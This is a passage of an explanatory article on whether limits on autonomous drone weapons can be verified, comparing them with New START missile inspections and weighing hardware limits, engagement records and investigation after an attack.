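Verification works better for nuclear missiles, mostly because they are large and slow to make. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that ran from 2011 to 2026, each side could deploy up to 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Satellites can photograph silos and submarine bases. Each missile had its own identification number, and inspectors could visit a base and check what they found against the state's declaration.

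Missiles pose a similar problem, because nobody can tell from outside whether one carries a single warhead or several. Inspectors therefore had the right to look under the nose cone, with a cover over the warheads to protect their design. A state could have added warheads after the inspectors left, much as the technician adds a model. But loading extra warheads onto a whole missile force takes months of work with cranes, trucks and guarded convoys, and the other side has a good chance of noticing.

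An inspection gives lasting assurance only if cheating takes longer than the time until the next check. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, about one every 20 days, with satellite monitoring in between. That is frequent enough to catch a change that takes months. The drone in the example can change in ten minutes, and satellites would not detect it.

### Is a partial check good enough?

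On this evidence, a ban on learned targeting could not be verified to the standard that states apply to missiles. Such a treaty might be worse than none, because honest states would give up something that dishonest ones kept. The Biological Weapons Convention offers some support for this concern, since it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons program while it was a member.

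Much of the December draft avoids the problem by recommending limits instead on the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. Software usually enforces these limits too, so a technician could remove them as easily as add a model, but breaking them tends to leave evidence outside the software. If a state has promised to keep its drones inside a declared area and one explodes 40 kilometers beyond it, investigators can use the crater to show where it exploded, though they'd still have to rule out a malfunction.

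Hardware can also enforce some of these limits. A drone with a 30-minute battery and a top speed of 60 kilometers an hour can't fly more than 30 kilometers through still air, whatever program it runs. A drone with one warhead can make only one attack. Inspectors can check a battery or a warhead much more easily than the origin of a number in a file, and a state would need time and parts to change the batteries or warheads across a fleet.

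Human control is harder to verify, because a radio link shows that an operator could have stepped in, but not whether anyone did. Engagement records could show this if states agreed to keep them. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the September preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control, which would leave inspectors with little to compare a weapon against.

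Investigation after an attack could also make up for weak inspections, at least once a weapon is in regular use. Suppose that 5 percent of the drones a state fires come down with readable memory. Over 50 attacks, the chance that investigators recover at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent

A state that used forbidden software widely would therefore probably be caught, but not one that stored it for use on the first day of a war. Military planners worry most about the second case.

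The choice of limit matters more than the inspection method. A ban on learned targeting would require inspectors to prove where software came from, and it would still permit a weapon that attacks any radar whose frequency matches a simple table. Limits on area, duration and targets would cover both kinds of weapon, and other countries would have a reasonable chance of noticing a serious violation. A ban on online learning would be harder to verify than those limits but easier than a ban on learned targeting. Inspectors could check it by comparing a model before and after a flight, and a state might accept it more readily because its own testers also want the fielded weapon to match the one they tested. But a technician could defeat this ban too by swapping the software over a cable, so it would need engagement records that include the software's hash.

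Governments have until 2028 to decide whether to add such a measure. The mandate allows it, but the states that build the most advanced weapons have so far been more interested in keeping inspectors away from their code.
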